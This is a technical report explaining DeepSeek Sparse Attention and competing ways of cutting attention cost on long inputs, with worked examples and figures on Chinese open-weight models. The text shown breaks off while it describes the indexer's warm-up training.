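# Sparse attention in Chinese open-weight AI models and the spread of technical methods between labs

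## Why long inputs are costly, and who releases open-weight models

DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces the computation needed to run a language model on long inputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in September 2025 in an experimental model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A small scoring network, called the indexer, picks out the earlier words that matter most for each word the model processes. Over the following year, several other Chinese developers built the method into their own models or designed related methods, and they released many of those models for anyone to download. People disagree about whether fast copying between labs speeds up the development of AI capabilities and whether it weakens oversight of downloadable models. Both questions depend in part on how much computation the method saves, and so on how much ordinary attention uses.

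### Attention and the KV cache

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and an attention part, which moves information between tokens.

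Nearly all current models use some descendant of the attention that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, described for machine translation. For every token, the layer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each earlier token (and with its own). A high score marks a token as relevant to the current one. For a whole text at once the operation is

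softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the multiplication by V gives a weighted average of the values. Suppose a program calls a function that it defined 3,000 lines earlier. When a well-trained model processes the call, some of its layers put heavy weight on the tokens of the definition, and information from the definition enters the vector for the call.

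Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing more extreme as the number of components, d, in each query and key increases. If those components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores push the softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. In models that generate text, a mask also sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so that no token draws on text that comes after it. Each layer runs many copies of this operation in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices.

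A text of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs of a token and an earlier one, and every attention head in every layer scores all of them, so doubling the text's length quadruples the work. Vaswani and colleagues knew this, but their inputs were sentences, which usually had fewer tokens than there were numbers in each token's vector. At that length, attention took less computation than the recurrent networks it replaced. For very long sequences, they suggested restricting each token's attention to nearby tokens, but left this for later work.

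Long inputs add work at both stages of running a model. The model first processes the input in one parallel pass, called prefill, and then generates the output one token at a time in a stage called decoding. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as new tokens arrive, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the number of comparisons in prefill grows with the square of the length, while the cache grows in proportion to it. With full attention, the model has to read the entire cache to generate each new token.

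That cache is large even when compressed. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, stores its keys and values in compressed form and still uses 93 KiB per token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of published model designs. At the model's maximum of 1,048,576 tokens, one conversation would fill about 100 gigabytes. A preview model that Tencent released in April 2026 keeps uncompressed keys and values in all 80 layers. It uses 320 KiB per token and would need about 86 gigabytes for a quarter as many tokens.

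### When attention dominates

Whether this matters depends on what else the model has to compute. Most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, in which a layer holds many small feed-forward networks instead of one large one. A router sends each token to a few of them, though all the parameters must stay in memory. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on GLM-5.2's predecessor, describes layers with 256 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one expert that every token uses. The model therefore has 744 billion parameters, but only about 40 billion are active for each token. *GLaM* (2021), an early report on such models, already counted the parameters activated per token separately from the total and used that count to match models that needed similar amounts of computation.

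A rough formula for the balance between the two costs follows from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They estimated the arithmetic for one token, in a single pass through a model with N parameters, as

2N + 2 × layers × length × width

The first term is the work of the parameters, each of which takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The second is the work of comparing tokens and averaging their values. Their models used every parameter for every token. For a mixture of experts N has to be the active parameters, and dividing the second term by the first gives

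attention cost / parameter cost ≈ layers × width × length / active parameters

GLM-5 has 78 layers, a width of 6,144 and 40 billion active parameters. It uses DeepSeek's sparse method, but in a model of the same shape with full attention, attention would take about 5% as much arithmetic as everything else at 4,096 tokens and about 157% as much at 131,072. The two amounts would be equal near 83,000 tokens, and at a million tokens attention would take more than twelve times as much arithmetic as everything else. Two other large Chinese models have similar ratios. With the dimensions that *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists for them, the ratio at 131,072 tokens is about 155% for DeepSeek-V3 and 179% for Kimi K2.

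This formula is approximate and mostly underestimates the computation attention takes. It treats the width of attention, meaning the combined length of the keys or values across all heads, as equal to the width of the model. In GLM-5 the 64 heads have keys of 192 numbers and values of 256, which makes attention between 2 and 2.7 times as wide as the formula assumes. On those figures, attention would already take as much computation as the rest of the model at somewhere between 31,000 and 42,000 tokens. The ratio is also an average over the whole text. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, derives the same two terms for training and halves the attention term because a token is compared only with those before it. Later tokens have more to attend to, so attention for a token generated at the end of a long text takes about twice the average computation. The formula also counts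 only arithmetic, not time or money. During decoding in particular, hardware may spend longer fetching the cache from memory than computing with it.

The same algebra explains why researchers could leave attention out of their compute estimates for years. In a conventional model the parameter count is about 12 × layers × width², and the ratio reduces to length / (12 × width). Kaplan and colleagues trained mostly on texts of 1,024 tokens, found the attention term negligible and dropped it, which left the familiar estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token. Mixtures of experts have changed the comparison for very large models. GLM-5 uses only some of its 744 billion parameters on each token, which reduces the rest of its computation so much that attention becomes the larger part on long inputs. If it kept its layers and width but used all its parameters on every token,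 attention would add only about 8% at 131,072 tokens.

### Why inputs grew long

These costs matter much more now that language models work as agents instead of only giving short answers to short questions. An agent works through a task in steps, calls tools such as a file search or a test run, and takes each result as new input. According to NVIDIA, which sells the hardware that long contexts occupy, an agent carries instructions, tool outputs, retrieved documents, code, logs and its own earlier reasoning from one step to the next. The model itself retains nothing between calls. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) explains that chat programs and coding agents therefore resend the conversation with every call unless they have first compacted it.

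The most direct measurement of real use comes from *TraceLab* (2026), which collected about 4,300 sessions over roughly eight months from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each user request led to an average of 8.8 model calls. The median call had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and added 875 tokens of new input and 214 of output. That context is well past the length at which attention would overtake the parameters in a model shaped like GLM-5.

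The server has often already processed those 119,000 tokens and holds their keys and values in the cache, which spares it a great deal of prefill. But each of the roughly 1,100 new tokens must still attend to all the earlier ones. At that position, a model of GLM-5's dimensions with full attention would spend nearly three times as much arithmetic on attention as on its parameters. (Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the dimensions of their models, so this figure does not measure the actual computation in those sessions.) Servers also lose cached data. In the same traces, they had to prefill 3.8 times as many tokens because of cache misses as because of new input. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that in the extreme case, with no reuse of the cache between calls, coding agents have to process about 21 times as many input tokens per output token as chatbots do.

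The cache takes up space even while a session is idle. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of production records from three applications, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent, and found that sessions spent far more time idle than running while the system still held their state.

This evidence is strong for coding agents but thin for other uses. The sample of 43 developers is small, and many people still use chatbots for short exchanges. Not every agent builds up one long history, either. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* includes a research agent that made 1,973 model calls in 5.6 hours, with separate histories for its supervisor, researchers and report writer. Developers can also discard history, as the GLM-5 team did for one web-browsing test, at the risk of losing something the model would need later.

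Most of the large developers have nonetheless moved towards longer inputs. The GLM-5 team extended the model's context from about 4,000 to 200,000 tokens during training, with an emphasis on agent data, and Raschka notes that GLM-5.2 raised the limit to 1,048,576. Besides agent work, another reason is that models that reason at length before answering generate many tokens, which also enter the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names both long reasoning and agent work as uses held back by the quadratic growth in attention's computation. DeepSeek's earlier report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), called reliance on ordinary attention an obstacle to both training and deployment. DeepSeek was presenting its own solution in both reports, but the arithmetic above independently supports its description of the problem.

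### The developers and what they release

The models in this report come mainly from eight Chinese companies. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, published the original method. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, develops the GLM series and wrote the GLM-5 report with Tsinghua University. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, publishes the Qwen family. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, described its own design in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, releases models under the name Hy. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, makes the MiMo models. Meituan, which runs a food delivery business, develops the LongCat models. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the variant its researchers designed for them.

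The table gives one model from each company, with figures from Raschka as his catalogue stood in late November 2026.

| Developer | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Maximum context (tokens) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1,048,576 | MIT |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,048,576 | Kimi K3 License |
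| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 1,048,576 | MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion (no experts) | 262,144 | Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 1,048,576 | MiniMax Community License |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 1,048,576 | Tencent Hy License 1.0 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 1,048,576 | MIT |
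| Meituan | LongCat (November 2026) | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | 524,288 | MIT |

All eight models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and a configuration file with details such as the number of layers, the widths and the type of attention. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, examine it or train it further, within the terms of the licence. The MIT and Apache licences permit almost any use, but a company's own licence may add conditions, and the terms can change between releases. For example, Tencent released a 770-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026 and the Hy4 version in the table under its own licence in November.

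Labs usually release a technical report with the weights, and sometimes working code. DeepSeek published code for running its V3.2 models expressly to make the details of its attention method unambiguous. These releases generally leave out the training data and much of the software that produced the model. The *GLM-5* report, which is typical, gives the size of the training corpus, 28.5 trillion tokens, and describes the kinds of filter the team applied to web pages and code, but nobody could reassemble the corpus from that description. An outside engineer can therefore see exactly how the attention in such a model works, and can run the model, but cannot train the same model from scratch.

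## Sparse attention compared with other ways to cut the cost

With full attention, both the number of comparisons and the size of the KV cache grow with the input, and a method that reduces one does not necessarily reduce the other. *The Sparse Attention Landscape* (Chen Zhang, 2026) separates research on what to store from research on what to compute. Classifying a single layer by both what it stores and what it computes gives four families of methods.

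| Family | Examples | What the layer stores | What it computes for a new token | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller entries | Grouped-query attention, MLA | A reduced entry for every token | A comparison with every earlier token | Long inputs remain expensive |
| Fixed window | Sliding-window attention | Entries for the most recent tokens | A comparison with each of those tokens | Older text is out of reach |
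| Fixed-size memory | Linear attention, including KDA | One matrix per head | One update and one reading of the matrix | Exact details blur |
| Learned selection | Sparse attention, including DSA | An entry for every token | A cheap score for earlier tokens, then attention over a few of them | The selection misses a token that mattered |

### Smaller entries for every token

In the original design, each head stores its own key and value for every token. If a layer has H heads and each key or value has d numbers, the cache grows by 2 × H × d numbers per token. Much of this data is probably redundant. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) cites earlier studies that found strong correlations between the heads of a layer.

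Grouped-query attention removes some of the redundancy by having several heads share one key and one value. A layer with 64 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, ordinarily stores 16,384 numbers per token. If every eight heads share a key and a value, it stores 2,048. The eight heads still have different queries, but they compare those queries with the same keys and average the same values, so they can extract less varied information from the text.

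Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, compresses the keys and values of all heads together. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations. Writing h for a token's vector as it enters the layer, they amount to the following steps:

1. **Project down.** The layer multiplies h by a learned matrix to get a much shorter latent vector, c = W_down h.
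2. **Add a position key.** A second matrix produces a small key, which the layer rotates by an angle that depends on the token's position: k_pos = RoPE(W_pos h). RoPE, short for rotary position embedding, is a common way to make attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are.
3. **Cache.** The server stores only c and k_pos. All heads share them.
4. **Recover.** Each head i has its own matrices for turning the latent vector back into a key and a value: k_i = W_key,i c and v_i = W_value,i c. Its complete key is k_i followed by k_pos.
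5. **Attend.** The head compares its query with the keys of all tokens so far and averages their values, as in ordinary attention.

*NVFP4-MLA* (2026), which is about storing this cache at lower numerical precision, gives the sizes as 512 numbers for the latent vector and 64 for the position key. In *Kimi K3*, the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, calculated the saving for Moonshot's largest model. With the model's 96 heads of 128 numbers each, ordinary attention would take 48 KB per token in each layer, while MLA takes about 1.125 KB.

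Step 4 looks wasteful, because the server would have to rebuild the keys of the whole text for every new token. It can avoid this by rearranging the multiplication, as *AMLA* (2025) explains:

q · (W_key c) = (W_keyᵀ q) · c

The server multiplies the query by W_key once and compares the result directly with the cached latent vectors. It can also average the latent vectors before applying the value matrix. The position key is kept separate because a rotation applied to the recovered keys would come between the query and W_key and would differ for every token, so one multiplied query would no longer work for all tokens.

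The rearrangement reduces memory traffic but adds arithmetic. Each head now compares the 512 numbers of the latent vector, plus the position key, instead of the usual 128 numbers. This tradeoff is often worthwhile during decoding, when fetching the cache can take longer than computing with it.

DeepSeek reports that MLA performs about as well as ordinary attention, so its main weakness is the computation and memory it still needs. In DeepSeek-V3, the output for token t is still a weighted sum over every token from 1 to t. The cache is smaller than with ordinary attention, but it still grows with each token. SGLang estimates that if all 93 layers of Kimi K3 used MLA, a request of a million tokens would need about 105 GB of memory on one GPU.

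### A fixed window

Sliding-window attention compares each token only with the last w tokens. A text of n tokens then needs about n × w comparisons instead of n²/2, and the layer no longer needs entries that have left the window. Zhang credits the French company Mistral with pioneering the method among open models, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss also use windows in some layers.

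At roughly 600 tokens a page, 4,096 tokens is about seven pages. When the model reaches page 100 of a contract, a layer with this window cannot directly read a clause on page 37. Some information from further back can still reach it, because the second layer reads vectors into which the first has already mixed earlier text, and each additional layer extends the reach by up to one window. But repeated averaging can lose details of the clause, and the model cannot go back to check its wording.

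For this reason, developers usually combine window layers with full-attention layers. By Zhang's count, they typically use one full-attention layer for every five to seven window layers. He reports that Xiaomi's mix reduces the cache per token to about a seventh. The reduction also depends on the serving software. Early systems kept all the old entries so that later requests with the same opening text could reuse them, which cancelled the benefit.

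### A fixed-size memory

Linear attention gives up the token-by-token record altogether. In full attention, the softmax applies an exponential to each match between a query and a key, so the layer has to keep every key until the query arrives. Without the softmax, the weight of an earlier token i is simply the dot product of its key with the current query, and the output becomes

o_t = Σ (q_t · k_i) v_i = (Σ k_i v_iᵀ)ᵀ q_t

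The sum in the last pair of brackets does not involve the query. The layer can therefore keep a running total, a matrix S, and discard the individual keys and values:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ  (write)

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t  (read)

In Kimi K3, S has 128 × 128 numbers per head. An ordinary head of the same size would store that many for 64 tokens, but S stays the same size even at a million tokens. The work per token is also constant. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at about 7 × 128² operations per head for that model's version of linear attention. A full-attention head needs about 4 × 128 operations for each earlier token, so by this count the linear head does less arithmetic once the text is longer than 224 tokens.

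A running total never removes anything, which causes errors when a fact changes. In SGLang's example, one sentence places a man called Zhang San in Beijing and a later one reports that he has moved to Shanghai. Suppose 1 stands for Beijing, 4 stands for Shanghai, and both sentences produce the key (1, 0). Because each value is a single number, S is a pair of numbers. The first sentence makes S (1, 0), and the second adds 4 × (1, 0), which makes it (5, 0). A query of (1, 0) for where Zhang San lives now returns 5, which stands for neither city.

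The delta rule, used in a design called DeltaNet, corrects this by first reading what the memory already holds for the key and then writing only the difference:

r_t = S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − r_t)ᵀ

For each token, the model computes β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to replace. In the example, the memory returns r = 1 for Zhang San, so the difference is 4 − 1 = 3. With β = 1, the layer adds 3 × (1, 0), S becomes (4, 0), and the query returns 4, for Shanghai. With β = 0.5, it would return 2.5, halfway between the two cities' values.

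Facts with different keys can still interfere with each other. Suppose the next sentence is about someone else and has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 2. Because this key partly overlaps with Zhang San's, the memory already returns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for it. The delta rule subtracts the excess of 0.4 along the new key, which leaves S = (3.76, −0.32). The new fact now reads back as exactly 2, but Zhang San's value has fallen from 4 to 3.76. Keys don't interfere only if they are at right angles to one another, and a space of 128 dimensions has room for at most 128 such keys. With more keys than that, SGLang notes, a model can manage the interference but not eliminate it.

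One way to manage it is to let old material fade. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole matrix by a single number between 0 and 1 before each write. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, developed at Moonshot, uses a separate number for each row of the matrix:

S̃_t = Diag(α_t) S_{t−1}

S_t = S̃_t + β_t k_t (v_t − S̃_tᵀ k_t)ᵀ

Here α is a list of 128 fading factors, which the model also recomputes for each token, and Diag(α) multiplies each row of S by its own factor. In the example, a single factor of 0.5 would halve everything, reducing Zhang San's value from 3.76 to 1.88. Separate factors of 1 and 0.5 would turn S into (3.76, −0.16) and leave his value unchanged. If all the factors are equal, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out. Even KDA cannot fade one fact on its own, because fading a row fades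 every fact that uses it.

Moonshot compared KDA with its predecessors by training two-layer models on three artificial tasks, with sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. The models had to repeat a string of random tokens in reverse order, recall the values paired with particular keys, and keep track of 64 separate stacks of items. The first task is hard for a memory of fixed size because no token in the string can be predicted or left out. KDA had the highest accuracy on all three tasks as the sequences grew longer. Mamba2, an older design that fades its memory but has no delta rule, failed all of them. These results support the reasoning behind the delta rule, but tests on such small models provide little evidence of how much a full-sized one can remember.

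Linear attention has limited capacity even with better update rules. In *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, published by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, Li Na (李娜, 2026) compares linear attention to taking notes while reading a book. The notes may preserve the themes very well, but a few hundred pages later they may not be enough to reconstruct a particular sentence on page 37.

The memory saving also shrinks somewhat in practice. An ordinary KV cache lets a server resume from any earlier point in a conversation because it keeps the entries up to that point. A KDA layer overwrites its matrix at every token, so the server has to save copies along the way. According to SemiAnalysis, the serving program vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt. Memory use therefore rises with length, though far more slowly than with an entry for every token.

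### Learned selection, and the cases that blur the lines

Sparse attention keeps an entry for every token but reads only some of them. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), the indexer picks which ones. The sentence on page 37 stays in the cache word for word, and the model can use it if the indexer ranks it highly enough. Otherwise, the layer computes its output as though the sentence did not exist. The model may still use the sentence later, because the indexer makes a new selection for the next token. Sparse attention is also likely to struggle when an answer is spread over more tokens than the layer may select, such as a count of how often a name occurs in a long novel.

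MLA and DSA are easy to confuse because DeepSeek developed both and both make long inputs more efficient to process. MLA reduces the data each layer caches but still compares every pair of tokens. Basic DSA skips most of the full comparisons but has to keep the whole cache, because any token might be selected later. Zhang concludes that selection alone does little to reduce the cache's memory use, which can exceed the size of the model at a million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 combines the two methods by selecting among MLA's latent vectors. Some later designs also merge groups of tokens into fewer entries before selecting.

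Sliding-window attention is also sparse, because it leaves out most pairs of tokens. It selects tokens by position alone, so a user can predict what it will leave out, whatever the text contains. An indexer selects tokens by content and can pick a sentence from any distance, but its mistakes are harder to predict because they depend on the text and the question.

H2O is a research method for shrinking the cache of an existing model. It tracks how much attention each token has received and deletes the cache entries of those that have received little, except the most recent ones. Like DSA, it selects tokens based on the content of the text. But H2O's deletions are permanent, so a deleted token is unavailable if a later question makes it important. DSA avoids this risk by keeping every token in the cache, which means it doesn't save memory as H2O does.

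### Why models mix several kinds of layer

A hybrid model belongs to more than one family, so the two questions have clear answers only for individual layers. Kimi K3, for example, has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers, mostly arranged in groups of three KDA layers followed by one MLA layer. The KDA layers process most of the text with little compute, and the MLA layers can look up the original tokens. A detail lost from the KDA layers' fixed-size memory is therefore less likely to be lost to the whole model.

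MiniMax arrived at a 7:1 mix after trying to do without full attention. Li reports, partly from the recollections of Zhong Yiran, who led the design, that an early model of about 15 billion parameters with only linear attention came close to an ordinary one. Larger models then had difficulty retrieving specific details from long texts. The team put full attention back in every eighth layer, and after about 3,700 smaller training experiments it trained MiniMax-01, with 456 billion parameters, in that form. Zhong described the hybrid as a fallback that guaranteed a minimum level of performance. (MiniMax later returned to full attention and then moved to sparse attention.)

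The clearest published comparison of mixes is an ablation in *Kimi Linear*. Moonshot trained small 16-layer models with the same amount of compute, varying only the ratio of KDA to MLA layers. The table gives their perplexity on held-out text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| KDA layers : MLA layers | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| 0:1 (MLA only) | 5.77 |
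| 1:1 | 5.66 |
| 3:1 | 5.65 |
| 7:1 | 5.70 |
| 15:1 | 5.82 |

Both extremes did worse than the mixtures, but the differences in the middle are tiny. The 3:1 and 1:1 models practically tied, so the stronger argument for 3:1 is that it needs half as many full-attention layers. The comparison shows that KDA can replace most full attention without harming ordinary prediction. But because Moonshot trained these models on texts of only 4,096 tokens, it is weak evidence about how many full-attention layers a model needs to find one sentence among a million tokens.

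*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), a study from outside Moonshot, recommends a similar range of three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer if a hybrid is to match an ordinary model's recall. Kimi's ratio is at the low end of that range, and MiniMax's is just above it. The best ratio probably also depends on the type of linear attention, because a model whose linear layers overwrite their memory more precisely should need fewer full-attention layers.

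Moonshot tested the 3:1 mix at a larger scale with a model of 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It reports that the hybrid outperformed an otherwise identical model with MLA in every layer, used up to 75% less KV cache and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. The 75% follows from the design, since three of every four layers no longer store anything per token, but the performance and speed figures are Moonshot's own.

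The same arithmetic limits what a hybrid can save. However efficient the linear layers become, a 3:1 model still uses full attention in about a quarter of its layers, and the number of comparisons in those layers grows with the square of the input length. In Kimi K3, the 24 MLA layers take about 27 KB of memory per token on each GPU, or 27 GB at a million tokens. The KDA layers take about 54 MB per request, as much as the MLA layers use for 2,000 tokens. For a very long input, nearly all the attention memory is therefore used by the full-attention layers, which the designers kept as a safeguard.

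During 2026, several developers began replacing those layers with sparse attention. Li describes two examples. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one sparse layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 KDA layers and 11 sparse ones. Moonshot made the same change in November. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 KDA layers but uses DSA in the other 24, where each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions. Those 24 layers still cache the exact wording of page 37, but the model can now retrieve it only if an indexer selects it.

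## How DeepSeek Sparse Attention works

DSA keeps a layer's attention in place and adds a step before it, in which an indexer selects tokens. The indexer must find the right tokens, and the rest of the model must learn to work with only those. DeepSeek had solved both problems differently in an earlier design.

### Native Sparse Attention

Seven months before DSA appeared, *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposed a layer that processes the earlier text in three ways at once. The team came from DeepSeek, Peking University and the University of Washington.

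The layer has three branches. The first summarizes the earlier text by cutting it into overlapping blocks of 32 tokens, with a new block starting every 16 tokens. A small network turns each block into a single key and a single value, and the current token attends to all of these summaries. The second branch attends to the original tokens in 16 larger blocks of 64 tokens each. It always includes the opening block and the two most recent, and chooses the other 13 by adding up the first branch's attention weights over each block and taking the highest totals. The third branch is a sliding window over the last 512 tokens. Nearby words are the easiest to learn from, and Yuan and colleagues feared that without a separate branch for them, the layer would learn too little about distant words. The layer multiplies each branch's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1 and adds the results.

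At 65,536 tokens, the layer reads 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, a total of 5,632 entries instead of 65,536. The number of summaries still grows with the length of the text, by one for every 16 tokens.

The word "native" refers to training with sparse attention from the start. Many earlier methods applied sparse attention only when running a model that had been trained with full attention. Yuan and colleagues objected that such a model has never learned to work without the skipped tokens. They cited a finding that the top 20% of attention scores cover only about 70% of the total. They trained one model with sparse attention and one with full attention, each with 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 270 billion tokens. On nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, the sparse model averaged 0.456 and the full-attention model 0.443. On LongBench,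 a set of tasks with long inputs, the averages were 0.469 and 0.437.

They also applied an ideal selector to the full-attention model. It computed all the attention scores and then kept only the highest, so it could never miss a high-scoring token, but it saved no time. The LongBench average still fell from 0.437 to 0.423, so even ideal selection slightly lowered the score of a model that had not trained with it.

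These results make it plausible that sparse attention need not make a model worse. But the designers ran the tests themselves, trained only one model of each kind, and used training texts of at most about 32,000 tokens. The gain of 0.013 on the general tests is too small to show that sparse attention improves a model.

Like the older design, DSA first scores the text using little compute, then applies exact attention to a small part of it. It drops the summaries, the separate window, the gates and the blocks, and selects individual tokens from anywhere in the text. This makes the layer simpler, but a passage that is not selected contributes nothing to that layer's output, whereas in the older design it still contributed through its summary. The formula also reserves no places for the opening of the text or for the most recent tokens.

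Selecting single tokens also goes against advice in *Native Sparse Attention*. Yuan and colleagues chose blocks because graphics processors read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data. DeepSeek made scattered reading practical by combining DSA with the form of MLA in which all heads share one latent vector per token, so every head can use each vector the processor fetches. The heads therefore also have to share one selection, even if different tokens would work better for different heads.

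### How the indexer chooses

For the token at position t, the indexer gives each earlier token s a score. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), the report that introduced the method, defines it as

I(t,s) = Σ_j w(t,j) × ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- j numbers the indexer's own heads, which are separate from the heads of the main attention.
- q(t,j) is the query of head j, a short vector that the indexer computes from the current token.
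- k(s) is the key of the earlier token. All the indexer's heads use the same key.
- w(t,j) is a single number, which the indexer also computes from the current token. It sets how much head j counts for this token.
- ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

The score resembles the first half of ordinary attention, in which queries are compared with keys. The indexer doesn't average values, and DeepSeek replaced the softmax with ReLU for speed. The indexer can also use FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits.

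The layer then keeps the k tokens with the highest scores and computes attention as usual over their MLA vectors alone. DeepSeek set k to 2,048, so the layer attends to every token if the text is shorter than that. Neither of DeepSeek's reports on the V3.2 models compares this value with others.

For example, suppose the text so far is the five tokens "password is heron. The", the model is now processing a second "password", and k is 2. (We leave out the current token, which could also select itself.) The indexer has two heads, one with query (1, 0) and weight 2, and the other with query (0, 1) and weight 1.

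| Earlier token | Key | Head 1 after ReLU | Head 2 after ReLU | Index score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| password | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 | Yes |
| is | (−1, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 | No |
| heron | (2, 4) | 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 | Yes |
| . | (−2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| The | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | No |

For "is", head 1 finds a mismatch of −1. Without ReLU, this would count as −2 and cancel the match that head 2 found.

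The scores of 7 and 8 only determine which tokens are selected. The main attention then uses its own queries and keys to weigh the two selected tokens. Suppose full attention would have given the five tokens weights of 0.30, 0.05, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10. With only "password" and "heron" left, the softmax raises their weights from 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.375 and 0.625, so that they add up to one.

Now suppose the indexer had picked "The" instead of "heron". The weights would be 0.75 for "password" and 0.25 for "The", which also add up to one. The layer would still produce an output of the normal form, but without "heron", the one word that mattered, and no one could tell from the weights that it was missing.

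### Counting the comparisons

With full attention, a text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 pairs if each token also attends to itself. With DSA, the first 2,048 tokens attend to everything so far, and each later token attends to exactly 2,048. The number of pairs is then

2,048 × 2,049 / 2 + (n − 2,048) × 2,048

| Length in tokens | Pairs with full attention | Pairs with DSA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
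| 2,048 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | 1 |
| 32,768 | 537 million | 65 million | 8 |
| 131,072 | 8.59 billion | 266 million | 32 |
| 1,048,576 | 550 billion | 2.15 billion | 256 |

These ratios are averages over the whole text. The last token of a 131,072-token text attends to 1/64 as many tokens as it would with full attention, which *LongCat Sparse Attention* describes as 98.4% sparsity.

But the indexer still has to score all 8.59 billion pairs, because the scores determine which tokens the main attention skips. The main attention's computation now grows in proportion to the length, while the indexer's still grows with the square of the length. DSA saves work only because an index score takes much less computation than a comparison in the main attention.

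According to *LongCat Sparse Attention*, the indexer typically has half as many heads as the main attention, with vectors about a third as long. This implies that an indexer score takes about a sixth as much arithmetic as the corresponding comparison in MLA, in the rearranged form that servers use for decoding. Main attention also has to average the values, which takes nearly as much arithmetic again, so its total is closer to twelve times the indexer's. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IndexCache*, likewise put the indexer's computational load per operation an order of magnitude below MLA's, partly because the indexer uses eight-bit arithmetic.

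If scoring a token takes a twelfth of the arithmetic of attending to it, scoring the earlier text takes as much arithmetic as attending to 2,048 tokens once the text reaches about 25,000 tokens. Beyond that length, the indexer uses more arithmetic than the sparse attention, which limits the total saving. At 131,072 tokens, the two together would need about a ninth of the arithmetic of full attention. At a million tokens, they would still need about a twelfth, even though the main attention then processes 256 times fewer pairs of tokens. These rough figures ignore the time it takes to sort scores and fetch scattered data.

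### Training the indexer and the model

DeepSeek built V3.2-Exp by adding an indexer to each layer of the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which already handled 128K (131,072) tokens. The new indexers started with random parameters, so if they had begun selecting tokens immediately, the model would have received an almost arbitrary 2,048 tokens from each long text.

In a first stage, the dense warm-up, the model therefore kept full attention and the indexer only learned to imitate it. DeepSeek froze all the other parameters. For each token, the training program added up the attention weights across all heads and rescaled them so that they summed to one. This gave a target distribution p over the earlier tokens. It also turned the index scores into a distribution q with a softmax and measured the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

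D(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s))

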